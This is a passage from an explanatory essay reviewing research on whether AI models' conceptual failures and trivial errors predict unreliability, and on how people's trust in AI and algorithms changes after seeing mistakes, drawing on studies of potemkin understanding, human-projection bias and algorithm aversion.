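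To see how common potemkins are, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined them correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then tested whether the models could use the concepts they had defined correctly, and reported "potemkin rates" of 0.55 for classifying examples, 0.40 for generating them and 0.40 for editing them.

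A critical forum post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that these figures are double the real error rates. This is true for classification, where the researchers doubled the rate so that 1 would mean guessing. The models actually misclassified about 28% of examples. But the post also halves the other two rates, and the note to the original table mentions scaling only for classification, so the 40% figures seem to be ordinary error rates.

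The post's better objection is that the study has no human comparison. Students often memorise definitions they can't apply, so this kind of failure isn't unique to machines. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they say no person who understood the concept would make, but they didn't measure how often people make them. The critic guesses that people would fail less than 20% to 30% of the time, and accepts that the results are some evidence that models generalise poorly. That seems about right. The formal argument is sound, but it depends on models misunderstanding concepts differently from people, which an error rate for models alone can't establish.

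*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) does compare models with people, using puzzles in which both had to work out the rule behind a set of coloured grids. Of the rules that fitted the examples, 5% of those from people (122 of 2,334) and 19% of those from models (158 of 844) relied on something other than the intended idea. As the Potemkin argument predicts, a correct answer from one of these models was therefore more likely than one from a person to rest on a shortcut that might fail on the next puzzle.

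Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested five newer models on similar puzzles. Besides solving each puzzle, the models had to write a program for its rule, judge whether examples followed the rule, produce a new example, repair a broken one, and work backwards from an answer. The models solved 63% to 89% of the puzzles but passed all five other tests on only 21% to 58%.

This drop may overstate the potemkin effect, because five tests give a model five chances to fail. Beger and colleagues retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles that it had previously passed in full. Testing it once in each of the five ways exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% when it was tested five times in a single way. Without the noisiest of the five tests, the figures were 15.0% and 14.4%. Most of these failures look like inconsistency, which a buyer could find by asking the same question again.

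Beger and colleagues put more weight on models contradicting themselves. When a model had written a correct program for a rule but got another test wrong, its program agreed with its wrong answer only 21% of the time. Low agreement is expected, since a correct program should disagree with a wrong answer. It shows that the model had found the right rule but failed to apply it, like a person who knows how to do long division but forgets to carry a digit. *CORE* (2025) reports the same gap in mathematics: models that failed an exercise could usually recite the relevant concept correctly afterwards.

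The most useful result for a buyer is the change in ranking. MiniMax M2.5 beat Kimi K2.5 on the ordinary puzzles, 72.9% to 63.4%, but Kimi won on all five tests together, 38.6% to 20.6%. Anyone who needed the rule for more than one purpose would have picked the wrong model by relying on the ordinary puzzle score.

Self-contradiction is not a dependable sign of a bad model either. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had ten models produce something and then judge their own work. In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" is correct, and then has to answer it. Some models rewrote the question successfully and then chose another answer, a failure that would look striking in a screenshot. But on a set of clinical cases, the models that were more consistent with themselves reproduced more of the mistakes that physicians had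 confirmed. If this held generally, a contradiction would be slight evidence in a model's favour. Ten models and one collection of known mistakes are far too little evidence to conclude that, but the result counts against treating incoherence as proof of unreliability.

### Does human difficulty predict AI error?

A trivial failure seems damning largely because people assume that what is easy or hard for them is also easy or hard for AI, an assumption called human projection. If it were true, a model that failed a question a child could answer would be very unlikely to answer one that requires an expert.

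The best-known study of this is by Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, *Nature*, 2024). They tested 32 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4, on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical tasks such as reformatting data. They rated each question's difficulty from 0 to 100 by how likely people thought an average person was to fail it. The models were right less often as difficulty rose, so human expectations were a useful guide to where errors would be more common.

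Zhou and colleagues found almost no level of difficulty low enough for the models to be consistently right, with easy science questions for GPT-4 the main exception. GPT-4's improvements over its predecessor were mostly on questions of medium and high difficulty. They mention that models able to add numbers of 50 digits or more could still fail to add 3913 and 92. Failing an easy sum therefore didn't mean that a model would fail a hard one.

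That study left out models that reason at length or use tools, which now do much of the skilled work. In a supplement, Zhou and colleagues collected dozens of failures from slightly later models, including OpenAI's o1-preview, but called them anecdotal. As with viral screenshots, nobody can calculate a failure rate from these examples.

More recent studies disagree, apparently in part because they compare different things. Within one kind of task, people and models often find the same items hard. *The Shared Word* (2026), a test using Dutch word puzzles, finds that models generally do better on items that more people solved, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 items on which all three human judgments were wrong. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports moderate agreement on puzzles that ask for words made from permitted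 letters, with some exceptions. For example, about 84% of people found "illicit", but models missed it 98.3% of the time.

Comparisons of which kinds of task people and models find difficult range from moderate agreement to outright reversal. These studies use rank correlation, which is 1 when people and models put the tasks in the same order of difficulty, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. *HUME* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 over 19 combinations of task and language. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (2026) finds no detectable link across 18 Vietnamese school exams from 2025. Students found the mathematics exam hardest, averaging 4.78 out of 10, but the open model Qwen3.5-27B scored 10. Eighteen exams are too few to rule out a modest correlation, but a strong one would probably have shown up.

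Kelly and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between people's accuracy and models' accuracy across 19 categories of their viral-style questions. People were most accurate on questions about pictures, at 84%, and less accurate on mathematical and rule-following ones, at 76%. The models scored 83% on the picture questions and 98% on the mathematical and rule-following ones. Some of this negative correlation probably comes from how the researchers chose the questions. They included only questions that at least one model got wrong. Where models are strong, such questions have to be more convoluted, so more people get them wrong too. The correlation shouldn't be applied to AI tasks in general.

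Expert labels of difficulty can be a poor guide to which questions a model will get wrong. In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), annotators marked questions on Indian financial regulation as easy, medium or hard by the number of reasoning steps required. Only three of the twelve models became steadily less accurate from easy to hard.

Models' results on questions that nearly everyone gets right depend heavily on where the questions came from. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes 518 questions about images that at least 85% of people answered correctly when they knew what to look for. Eleven strong models all answered 261 of them correctly, and only two questions were missed by nine or more of the models. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) uses tasks such as counting the separate regions in a drawing. Its three human participants averaged 96.1%, while the best of six models, GPT-5.5,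 scored 10.6%. Failure on this second set is nearly universal among the models tested, so it is almost no help in choosing which of them to buy, but it would matter a great deal to someone who needed a machine to count regions in drawings.

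## Do errors on easy tasks damage trust more than errors on hard ones?

How hard a task is for humans is a poor guide to where an AI system will fail, but people may rely on it anyway. If they do, a system that fails on easy tasks will lose more trust than one that makes the same number of mistakes on hard tasks. Most experiments that asked people what they believed about a system have found this effect, though it is often small. A 2026 experiment that measured what people would pay to use a system did not find it.

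### Missed targets and mislabelled jackets

In 2006, the human-factors researchers Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson published two experiments in which people searched for a target with the help of an automated aid. In the first, the aid missed targets on either easy or difficult trials. In the second, it made either misses or false alarms, on difficult trials only or on both easy and difficult trials. In both experiments, people who saw the aid fail on easy trials trusted it less on the difficult trials and disagreed with it more often.

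Disagreeing with the aid hurt users' overall performance. In the first experiment, the aid that missed easy targets did not miss the difficult ones, which people most need help finding, so its users were overruling it when it could help them most. They also began to report targets on weaker evidence. Misses and false alarms had similar effects. Madhavan and colleagues recommended telling operators specifically what an aid is bad at, so that they can judge when it is likely to be more accurate than they are.

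Errors on easy tasks might also damage trust more simply because people notice them. In *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023) first had 54 people sort sentences in which shoppers had described either a jacket or a laptop. Everyone got the easy ones right, such as "it needs to have lots of pockets and a hood too". Between 70% and 80% of people got the difficult ones right. On the impossible ones, such as "I am going to buy a new cheap one", people did about as well as if they had guessed at random.

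Another 225 people each saw one of five invented classifiers label 30 sentences as "jacket" or "laptop", and said whether they agreed with each label. Three of the classifiers each got eight labels wrong, which made them 73% accurate. They differed only in whether those mistakes were all on easy, difficult or impossible sentences. Participants never learned which labels were wrong. When asked afterwards how many were right, they put accuracy at 66% for the classifier whose mistakes were on easy sentences, 73% for the one whose mistakes were on difficult sentences and 78% for the one whose mistakes were on impossible ones.

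Papenmeier and colleagues also report how often people agreed with the labels on each type of sentence, which helps explain the spread. The classifier that failed on easy sentences labelled only 20% of them correctly. People accepted 21% of its labels on those sentences, so they caught nearly every mistake. The classifier that failed on impossible sentences also labelled only 20% of them correctly, but people accepted 67% of its labels on those. Some explained that they had agreed when in doubt.

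Going by these figures, easy errors carry little or no extra penalty. Across all 30 sentences, people accepted 64% of the labels from the classifier with easy errors and estimated its accuracy at 66%, slightly higher than their own answers implied. For the classifier with impossible errors, they accepted 86% but estimated only 78%. If people punished easy errors especially harshly, we would expect the estimate to fall below the acceptance rate for the classifier with easy errors instead. People tend to hedge such estimates towards the middle, which could hide a small penalty, but whether they notice the errors seems to explain most of the effect.

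Unlike in the target-detection experiments, the easy errors also didn't lower people's opinion of the other labels. People who had seen the easy errors accepted 91% of the correct labels on difficult sentences and 80% of those on impossible sentences, compared with 90% and 78% among people whose classifier had made its mistakes elsewhere. One possible reason is that Papenmeier and colleagues didn't say who or what had produced the labels, so participants may not have been forming an opinion of a machine.

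Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, made sure that participants could tell when a computer aid was wrong. In each of 40 rounds, the 75 participants tried to recognise which of two pictures they had seen before, received the aid's recommendation, chose again and learned whether their final choice was correct. They then rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. An item was "easy" for a participant who had got it right without help.

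When both the recommendation and the final choice were wrong, trust fell by 5.0 points if the person had started with the right answer and by 4.2 points if they had started with the wrong one. The evidence for this difference is weak, because one at least this large would appear about 7% of the time if there were no real effect (p = 0.07). The people who started with the right answer had also given it up for a wrong one. When people started with the right answer and ignored the bad advice, their trust fell by only 3.7 points, less than it did for items they couldn't do themselves. People may have mostly resented losing a correct answer.

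### Judging a machine like a student

A teacher who sees a student fail to multiply 6 by 7 will reasonably doubt that the student can do calculus. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) propose that human projection leads people to judge AI in the same way.

The first part is an "ability model" of performance, in which each person or machine has a single level of ability in a subject and each task has a level of difficulty. The chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. The model also assumes that failing an easy task is stronger evidence of low ability than failing a hard one, and that succeeding at a hard task is stronger evidence of high ability than succeeding at an easy one.

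Suppose a strong student fails 2% of easy questions and 70% of hard ones, while a weak student fails 12% and 95%. The weak student is 12 ÷ 2 = 6 times as likely to fail an easy question, but only 95 ÷ 70, or about 1.4, times as likely to fail a hard one. These are the likelihood ratios in Bayes' rule, so anyone who believes the model *should* lose more confidence after a failure on an easy question. This reasoning is sound for students, and the scoring of standardised exams relies on similar assumptions.

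The mistake comes from the second part, which concerns the difficulty that people put into the model:

perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for AI

Here λ is the degree of projection, from 0 to 1. Someone with λ = 0 knows which tasks are hard for the AI and judges its failures accordingly, while someone with λ = 1 assumes that every task is exactly as hard for the AI as it is for people. If the AI's errors are unrelated to human difficulty, the person with λ = 1 will still treat a failure on an easy question as six times as likely to come from a weak system as from a strong one, when the true ratio may be no higher than for a hard question.

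Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. They measured each problem's difficulty as the share of adults who got it wrong, with an average of about 41 answers per problem. People were right 67% of the time and ChatGPT 3.5 (August 2023 version) 82%. ChatGPT failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, and a problem's difficulty for people explained only 0.2% of the variation in ChatGPT's results.

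Next, 911 people each tried ten of the problems and estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved each one, with a small payment for accuracy. Another 222 people made the same estimates for a randomly chosen human. Those judging ChatGPT expected it to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest. Their estimates fell by about 3 points for every 10-point increase in human difficulty. Accurate estimates would hardly have changed, so people expected too much of ChatGPT on easy problems and too little on hard ones.

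Estimates of human performance fell about twice as steeply with difficulty as estimates for ChatGPT. But Dreyfuss and Raux found that among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about human performance, estimates for humans fell at nearly the same rate as those for ChatGPT. Part of the gap may therefore arise because people think machines are good at mathematics, and very able students struggle less with hard problems. This makes the gap weaker evidence that people only partly apply the student model to machines.

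In the next part of the experiment, participants estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving one very hard problem. They then saw its answer to a different problem, marked right or wrong, and estimated the chance again. As the ability model predicts, a failure on an easy problem lowered the estimate more than a failure on a hard one, but only slightly. The drop shrank by 0.076 percentage points for each extra point of difficulty. The easy problems that ChatGPT failed had an average difficulty of 9 and the hard ones 77, so an easy failure lowered the estimate by about 5 percentage points more (0.076 × 68).

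The effect of success was larger. Solving a hard problem raised the estimate about 13 points more than solving an easy one did. Human projection may therefore lead people to overrate a system that passes difficult exams more than it leads them to underrate one that can't count letters.

The 5-point figure may be too low. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people may also reason directly from one problem to a similar one. The problem being predicted was always hard, so a failure on another hard problem was more obviously relevant to it, which would have partly cancelled the effect of ability. But a buyer who sees a chatbot miscount letters and then considers it for contract work is also judging a hard task from a failure on an easy one, so the smaller figure may be the more realistic one.

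The participants sensibly assumed that ChatGPT would do worse on problems that people find harder, though this turned out to be wrong for this model and these problems. Dreyfuss and Raux compare them with someone who knows that ChatGPT doesn't reason like a person and therefore expects human difficulty to make no difference. But Zhou and colleagues found that models from the same period did become less accurate as questions got harder for people, and anyone familiar with that result would probably have expected the same pattern here.

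The assumption makes people worse at judging AI than at judging each other. Using school chemistry and logic problems, Vafa and colleagues showed people one answer and asked them to predict whether the same person or language model would get another question right. Participants' confidence tracked other people's performance better than the models' performance. People have a lifetime of practice in using one thing a person knows to guess what else they know, and much of that practice doesn't carry over to language models.

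### Two equally useless answers

Dreyfuss and Raux's other test of projection is closer to the glue pizza case than their mathematics test, because mathematics errors are rarely funny and this test compared sensible-looking mistakes with absurd ones. It used Dewey, a chatbot on ParentData, the parenting website created by the economist Emily Oster. Dewey matches a parent's question to a stock of answers that people have checked, rather than writing its own, and displays the closest match if its confidence is high enough. When it makes a mistake, it gives a good answer to a different question.

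Suppose a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy. One wrong answer explains whether to install the seat in the front or the back of the car, and another recommends a brand of baby food. Neither helps, but a distracted person could conceivably make the first mistake. Dreyfuss and Raux searched real conversations for pairs like this, in which two parents asked the same question in different words and both got useless answers. They labelled about 2,200 conversations by hand and found around 40 candidate pairs.

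They then had one group of parents rate each answer's usefulness from 1 to 5, and another group estimate the chance that "a reasonable human would misunderstand" the question in the same way. Five pairs met the requirement that the two answers be equally useless but clearly differ in how reasonable the mistake looked.

In the main experiment, 905 current or expecting parents each read five conversations. The first three were the same for everyone and contained helpful answers. The last two contained failures: 451 people saw more reasonable ones, and 454 saw less reasonable ones. After each conversation, participants estimated how often Dewey answered correctly and rated their trust in it. Both measures fell after the failures, but the fall in estimated performance was 80% larger for people who saw the less reasonable failures, and the fall in trust was 75% larger.

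At the end, participants could choose a link to the chatbot, Dewey, or a link to more than 500 parenting articles. Of those who had seen reasonable mistakes, 49% chose Dewey, compared with 39% of those who had seen unreasonable ones (p = 0.005). Dreyfuss and Raux also found that 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second used Dewey in the following three weeks, or roughly 15 people and 6. The difference is in the expected direction, but there were too few users to put much weight on the exact ratio.

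The experiment is the strongest evidence that absurdity itself damages trust, because both groups saw the same number of failures and the wrong answers were equally useless to the person asking. It is less clear that participants were wrong to react this way. Dreyfuss and Raux argue that a human's notion of a reasonable error shouldn't matter, because Dewey always displays the answer that its own measure of similarity ranks highest. But participants didn't know how good that measure was. A chatbot that confuses car seats with baby food may well have a worse measure than a chatbot that confuses two questions about car seats. If so, the absurd answer was evidence about the quality of its other answers.

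Dewey was highly accurate, so the people who turned away from it lost out. But the experiment can't show whether people would be wrong to apply the same rule to chatbots in general. Testing that would require comparing many chatbots to see whether those that make more absurd errors also make more errors overall. The experiment also used only five pairs of conversations, chosen because the contrast was large, so the 10-point gap is probably bigger than a typical pair of mistakes would produce.

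### What people would pay

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, expected the same pattern in what people were willing to pay. They recruited 577 American adults and showed each an AI tool attempting ten diagrams from written instructions. The simplest diagram was a chain of three boxes, and the most complex had seven boxes and a fork. Depending on the group, the tool made one, three or five errors, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams.

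Participants guessed whether the tool would succeed at each diagram and earned 10 cents for each correct guess. They then saw a summary of its results, including the percentage of errors. In the second phase, they looked at eight new diagrams and bid for the chance to use the tool on each, writing the instructions themselves. They would receive 50 cents if the tool produced the right diagram.

The bidding followed a standard procedure designed to reveal what something is worth to a person. The computer draws a random price, and anyone who bid at least that much pays the price and uses the tool. Bidding too high risks paying more than the attempt is worth, and bidding too low risks missing a bargain. For someone who cares only about average winnings, the best bid is therefore

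bid = chance of success × $0.50

More errors reduced the bids, which averaged $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. But whether the errors were on easy or hard diagrams made no statistically significant difference (p = 0.161). Bids averaged $0.23 after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, a gap of a little over one cent before rounding. The gap didn't grow when people saw several errors instead of one.

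The experiment was a fair test of a hypothesis the researchers had registered in advance, and the results did not support it. They are not strong evidence that the effect is zero, however. Given the reported standard error, the data are compatible with anything from an extra penalty of about a cent for errors on hard tasks to an extra penalty of three or four cents for errors on easy ones. By comparison, the penalty for going from one error to three was three cents, and from three to five it was two. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that making errors on easy diagrams rather than hard ones is as damaging as making two additional errors.

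Anthis and colleagues tried to test that possibility too. They decided in advance that three easy-task errors would count as "at least as bad" as five hard-task errors if bids after the easy ones were no more than five cents higher, and the results met that criterion. However, five cents is about twice the effect of two extra errors, so the results could have met it even if it made no difference which diagrams the tool failed. The equivalent comparison between one easy error and three hard ones narrowly missed significance.

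Stated opinions moved slightly more than bids. Before and after the experiment, participants rated statements such as "Using AI increases my productivity". Seeing errors on easy tasks lowered these ratings by 0.09 points relative to seeing errors on hard tasks. The p-value was 0.036 on a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. Because the registered hypotheses were about bids, a two-sided test would be more cautious for these ratings, and would give a p-value of about 0.07.

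The questions were about AI in general, not the diagram tool. If the shift is real, a few botched diagrams slightly lowered people's expectations of AI as a whole but hardly changed what they would pay for the tool itself. People generalize in the same way when they share a screenshot of a chatbot miscounting the letters in "strawberry" as evidence about all AI.

Among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, however, those who had seen five easy-task errors bid significantly less than those who had seen five hard-task errors. They also bid about nine cents less than people in the same condition who follow AI more closely. Anthis and colleagues found this by comparing many subgroups after the fact. They corrected for the number of comparisons, but the finding still needs to be tested on a fresh sample. It would make sense if people who know little about AI can judge it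 only by comparison with human ability.

### Why the results differ

The experiments may disagree less than they appear to. In Dreyfuss and Raux's mathematics experiment, an easy failure lowered the estimated chance of success by about 5 percentage points more than a hard failure. With a reward of 50 cents, that difference is worth 2.5 cents, which is within the margin of error of Anthis and colleagues' result.

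The bids were also an insensitive measure of how reliable participants thought the tool was. A tool that succeeds 90% of the time is worth $0.45 per attempt, and one that succeeds half the time is worth $0.25. Someone who took the ten demonstrations at face value would therefore have bid 20 cents less after five errors than after one, but the actual difference was six cents. Participants also had to consider other things, such as whether they could write good instructions, and some may have disliked gambling. If bids reflected only about a third of the change in the tool's success rate, a 5-point difference in belief would have changed them by less than one cent.

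Averaging the bids may also have hidden strong, sensible reactions. A person who learned that the tool fails on simple diagrams should bid less for simple diagrams and more for complex ones. Across eight diagrams of mixed difficulty, these changes could cancel out and leave the average almost unchanged.

The Dewey experiment casts doubt on the idea that people say they distrust a system that makes silly mistakes but use it anyway, because choosing a link is behaviour and it changed by 10 points. However, the choice was free and the articles were a decent alternative. A small loss of trust can easily decide between two free options, while a person with money at stake has a reason to think about the tool's success rate. This explanation fits both results, but nobody has tested it by offering the same people the same system both free and at a price.

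The easy and hard tasks were also closer in difficulty in the diagram experiment. Most adults could draw a diagram of seven boxes with a fork, though it would take longer than drawing three boxes in a row. More than three-quarters of the people who tried the hard mathematics problems failed to solve them. Someone who sees a tool fail on the seven-box diagram may think it should have managed that too. If so, both groups saw errors on fairly easy tasks.

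A wrong diagram is also not especially absurd. Nobody would post a missing arrow between two boxes online, even if the diagram was simple. In the Dewey experiment, the questions were equally hard and only the strangeness of the answers differed. That experiment found the clearest effect on behaviour, which suggests that studies of "easy" errors may be measuring the wrong thing. People might lose trust in a system when it gives an answer that no sensible person would give, however hard the question. If so, the advice to put glue on pizza would do more damage than a wrong answer to an easy sum. This explanation seems the most promising, but it rests on a comparison between experiments that differ in many other ways.

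Anthis and colleagues favour an explanation based on how easily people can learn the pattern of errors. Their participants saw the diagrams in order of complexity or in reverse, so the errors came in a block and the pattern was fairly obvious. A tool that always fails on simple diagrams is odd but predictable. They compare such a tool to a calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic and useless at conversation. People readily rely on a calculator because they know what it can do.

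*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), a theoretical paper about systems whose reliability varies sharply between similar tasks, makes an economic argument for the same view. If users can tell where a system is reliable, they can give it only those tasks, and its weaknesses elsewhere do them little harm. The paper also describes an "abstention trap", in which users try only the tasks they already think are safe and so never discover that the system has improved at others. A parent who gives up on Dewey after the baby food answer is in a similar trap, because two strange answers don't reveal a pattern and the parent has stopped asking the questions that might.

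Another plausible explanation is that participants in the diagram experiment saw a summary of the tool's errors. Everyone who saw three errors was also told that the tool had failed 30% of the time, whichever diagrams it had failed on. This may have kept people from judging the tool by one memorable mistake. Participants in the mathematics experiment saw only a single answer, and those who judged the jacket labels had to estimate the error rate themselves. The explanation is encouraging because error rates are easy to display. However, bids responded only weakly to the error rate, so the summary can't have determined most people's judgments. None of these experiments tested the summary's effect by showing it to only some participants.

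Anthis and colleagues propose a follow-up that would vary both task difficulty and how easy the error pattern is to spot. For example, the tool might fail whenever a label contains an unusual character, or it might fail at random. They expect unpredictable errors to reduce use more than errors on easy tasks do. If so, people would be more willing to use a chatbot that always miscounts letters than one whose mistakes seem more understandable but are unpredictable.

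## Is a machine's mistake judged more harshly than a person's, and does trust recover?

The experiments on easy and hard errors covered only machines, but an institution usually has to compare a machine with the people who would otherwise do the work. If officials forgive a colleague for an error that would make them drop an AI tool, they may keep the colleague even when the tool is wrong less often. Psychologists call it algorithm aversion when people avoid an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it outperforms the human alternative.

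### Betting against the better forecaster

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named the effect in *Algorithm Aversion* and tested it in five studies. In the first, 361 people acted as university admissions officers. For each of a series of real business students, they read eight facts, such as test scores and interview quality, and predicted how the student had ranked among classmates. A statistical model also predicted the rankings from the same facts.

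In a practice round, some participants watched the model make 15 predictions and learned the true result each time. Others made 15 predictions themselves with the same feedback, a third group did both, and a fourth skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own predictions or the model's for ten new students. Each prediction within five percentiles of the truth earned $1.

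The model predicted better than the participants, though not very well. It would have earned them $1.78 on average, against $1.38 for their own predictions, so betting on themselves cost them about 22% of their expected earnings. In two later studies, people ranked American states by their number of departing airline passengers, and their forecasts had 90% to 97% more error than the model's, compared with 15% to 29% more in the forecasts about business students.

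In all four studies that varied what participants saw, those who had watched the model forecast were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. Watching a person forecast did not significantly reduce the share who bet on the person, even though the person's errors were larger. Of the participants who saw both, 83% saw the model outperform the person. They were still less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform, although in one of the four studies this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11).

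The larger airline study also asked people how accurate they expected the forecasts to be, and experience improved some of their estimates. People who had seen no forecasts thought the model would get 30 of the 50 states exactly right, while those who had seen both the model's forecasts and their own thought it would get 16. The true figure was 6. But experience also made people too pessimistic about the model's average error. Those who had seen both sets of forecasts put it at 6.5 ranks when it was 4.4, and put their own at 8.3, which was almost exactly right. They therefore still expected the model to have the smaller error. Among people who expected the model to be exactly right more often than they were, 63% of those who hadn't seen its forecasts bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had.

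Part of the asymmetry may come from people's attachment to their own judgment. In the first study, watching the model lowered people's confidence in it by 0.55 points on a five-point scale, while making their own errors lowered their confidence in themselves by only 0.23. In the last study, people compared the model with another participant instead of themselves, and the gap was much smaller: confidence fell by 0.44 points for the model and 0.32 for the other person. This comparison is between two separate studies. The person's errors were also larger than the model's, so even equal drops would have been unfair to the model. But a manager choosing between a tool and a colleague may be less biased against the tool than a professional choosing between a tool and their own opinion.

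The model's mistakes were all ordinary misses on forecasts that nobody could get exactly right every time. People can therefore turn away from a better system without seeing a vivid trivial failure. These studies can't show whether a silly mistake would have turned more of them away.

### One bad recommendation

Dietvorst and colleagues' participants saw the person and the model make different errors. Prahl and Van Swol's *Understanding algorithm aversion* (2017) instead compared how people react to bad advice from a human or an automated adviser. According to Quartz, 160 undergraduates forecast hospital room scheduling, an unfamiliar task, with advice from either an "advanced computer system" or a human specialist in managing operating rooms. Partway through the 14 trials, the adviser made a bad recommendation. Use of the computer's advice fell from 70% to less than 45%, while use of the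 human's advice fell by only about 5%.

The students reported equal trust in both advisers at the start, and the difference appeared only after the error, so they had no general preference for the human. They also said they had much more in common with the human adviser, although they never got to know that person.

In his dissertation, *Mortal Versus Machine*, Prahl (2018) attributes the reaction to people's expectations of machines. They assume that automation will be consistent and nearly perfect, while they expect a human to slip occasionally. This would account for both the high initial trust and its steep fall.

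Someone who judges a computer's mistake more harshly than a person's may be applying Bayes' rule correctly to a false belief. Suppose they think that a sound computer gives bad advice 1% of the time and a faulty one 20%. One bad recommendation is then 20 times as likely to come from a faulty computer as from a sound one. If they think that a good specialist gives bad advice 10% of the time and a poor one 20%, the same recommendation is only twice as likely to come from a poor specialist as from a good one. The belief that a sound computer rarely errs is reasonable for a payroll program, but wrong for forecasting, where even the best system will often miss, and for a language model, which may answer the same question differently on different runs.

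In another of Prahl's experiments, the adviser changed halfway through 20 forecasts. People at first used an automated adviser more if it had replaced a human than if it had replaced another machine. After bad advice, they used the human's replacement less than the machine's and rated its advice lower in quality. If this happens in workplaces too, people will be least tolerant of an AI tool's errors when it takes over a person's job, which is also when institutions are likely to be watching it most closely.

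An AI error also lowers people's opinions of other AI systems, and by more than a comparable human error lowers their opinions of other people, according to *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*, a set of four experiments from 2026. This is apparently because people see AI as inflexible and unable to learn. Generalising more widely about AI than about people is partly justified, because many language models have similar designs and training data. All four chatbots in the original car wash post, for example, gave the same wrong answer. That is a reason to doubt other chatbots on similar questions, but not to doubt an unrelated program that reads X-rays.

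The double standard may depend partly on custom. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, had 1,199 people across two studies judge mistakes by humans and algorithms. Participants judged the algorithm's mistake more harshly when they read that people conventionally made the decision, but this bias shrank or disappeared when they read that algorithms conventionally did. The effect of this framing was especially strong when participants recommended who should make the decision in future, and in some cases they became biased against the human instead. This suggests that people are partly reacting to a departure from normal practice, and that an AI tool's mistakes may be judged less harshly once its use is routine.

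### When people prefer the machine

Other experiments find the opposite preference, which Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, named after their result. They gave people identical advice and changed only its label. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, read that either an algorithm or other people had put it at 163 pounds, and guessed again. The true weight was 164. The researchers measured how far each person moved:

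weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The average was 0.45 when the advice came from an algorithm and 0.30 when it came from people. At those averages, someone whose first estimate was 143 pounds would move to 152 after advice from the algorithm and to 149 after the same advice from people. People also favoured the algorithm's advice when they forecast the popularity of songs and when they predicted romantic attraction. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the attraction result, and on average the researchers expected people to favour human advice.

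These results are compatible with those of Dietvorst and colleagues because the participants in Logg and colleagues' studies had not seen the algorithm make a mistake. In one experiment, Logg and colleagues reused the airline task without showing anyone past results. They found that 88% of people bet on the algorithm when the alternative was another participant's estimate, and 66% did when it was their own. In Dietvorst and colleagues' studies, too, people who hadn't seen the model perform tended to prefer it or to be indifferent.

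People can also prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's and still give it too little weight. In a further experiment, participants learned that an algorithm's advice drew on 314 people's estimates, while the human advice came from one randomly chosen person. They gave the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.34 and the person's 0.24. By Logg and colleagues' standard, the best weights would have been 1 for the algorithm and 0.5 for the person.

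Recent reviews agree that neither pattern is universal. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) combines 442 results from 163 studies with about 82,000 participants. It reports differences in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 moderate. People favoured AI by 0.27 when they saw it as more capable than humans and felt no need for a decision tailored to the individual. Otherwise they favoured humans by 0.50. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), a review of consumer research, finds an average resistance to AI of 0.21, but argues that this resistance depends on context, is changing quickly and often results from how researchers study it. Only 67 of the review's 440 results measured behaviour.

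That last number matters because people's stated preferences are a poor guide to what they use. Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, found that knowing which source people preferred didn't help predict whether or how they used its advice. Not every new test finds an aversion to algorithms. In the preregistered experiment reported in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025), people who evaluated answers to economic questions did not systematically favour the human ones.

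People are most likely to prefer the machine when the task seems suited to calculation, the alternative is a stranger and they haven't seen the machine make a mistake. They are more likely to prefer human judgment when they have seen the machine err, believe the case needs individual attention or are confident in their own judgment. Dietvorst and colleagues paid some participants for getting within 20 percentiles of the truth instead of 5. The easier target made people more confident in themselves but not in the model, and fewer of them chose the model.

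The averages in these reviews combine many kinds of comparison, so they don't show how people react to an error. *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts* (2025) is more useful on that point. In one of its experiments, telling people how accurate the two kinds of forecast were could eliminate the effects of feedback on their choice. In Dietvorst and colleagues' studies, people saw up to 15 results from each forecaster and had to work out the averages in their heads, and the aversion to the algorithm remained. A stated accuracy rate may reduce the aversion more than seeing the individual results does. That would also help explain the result of Anthis and colleagues' diagram experiment, where everyone saw the tool's error rate.

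### Whether trust comes back

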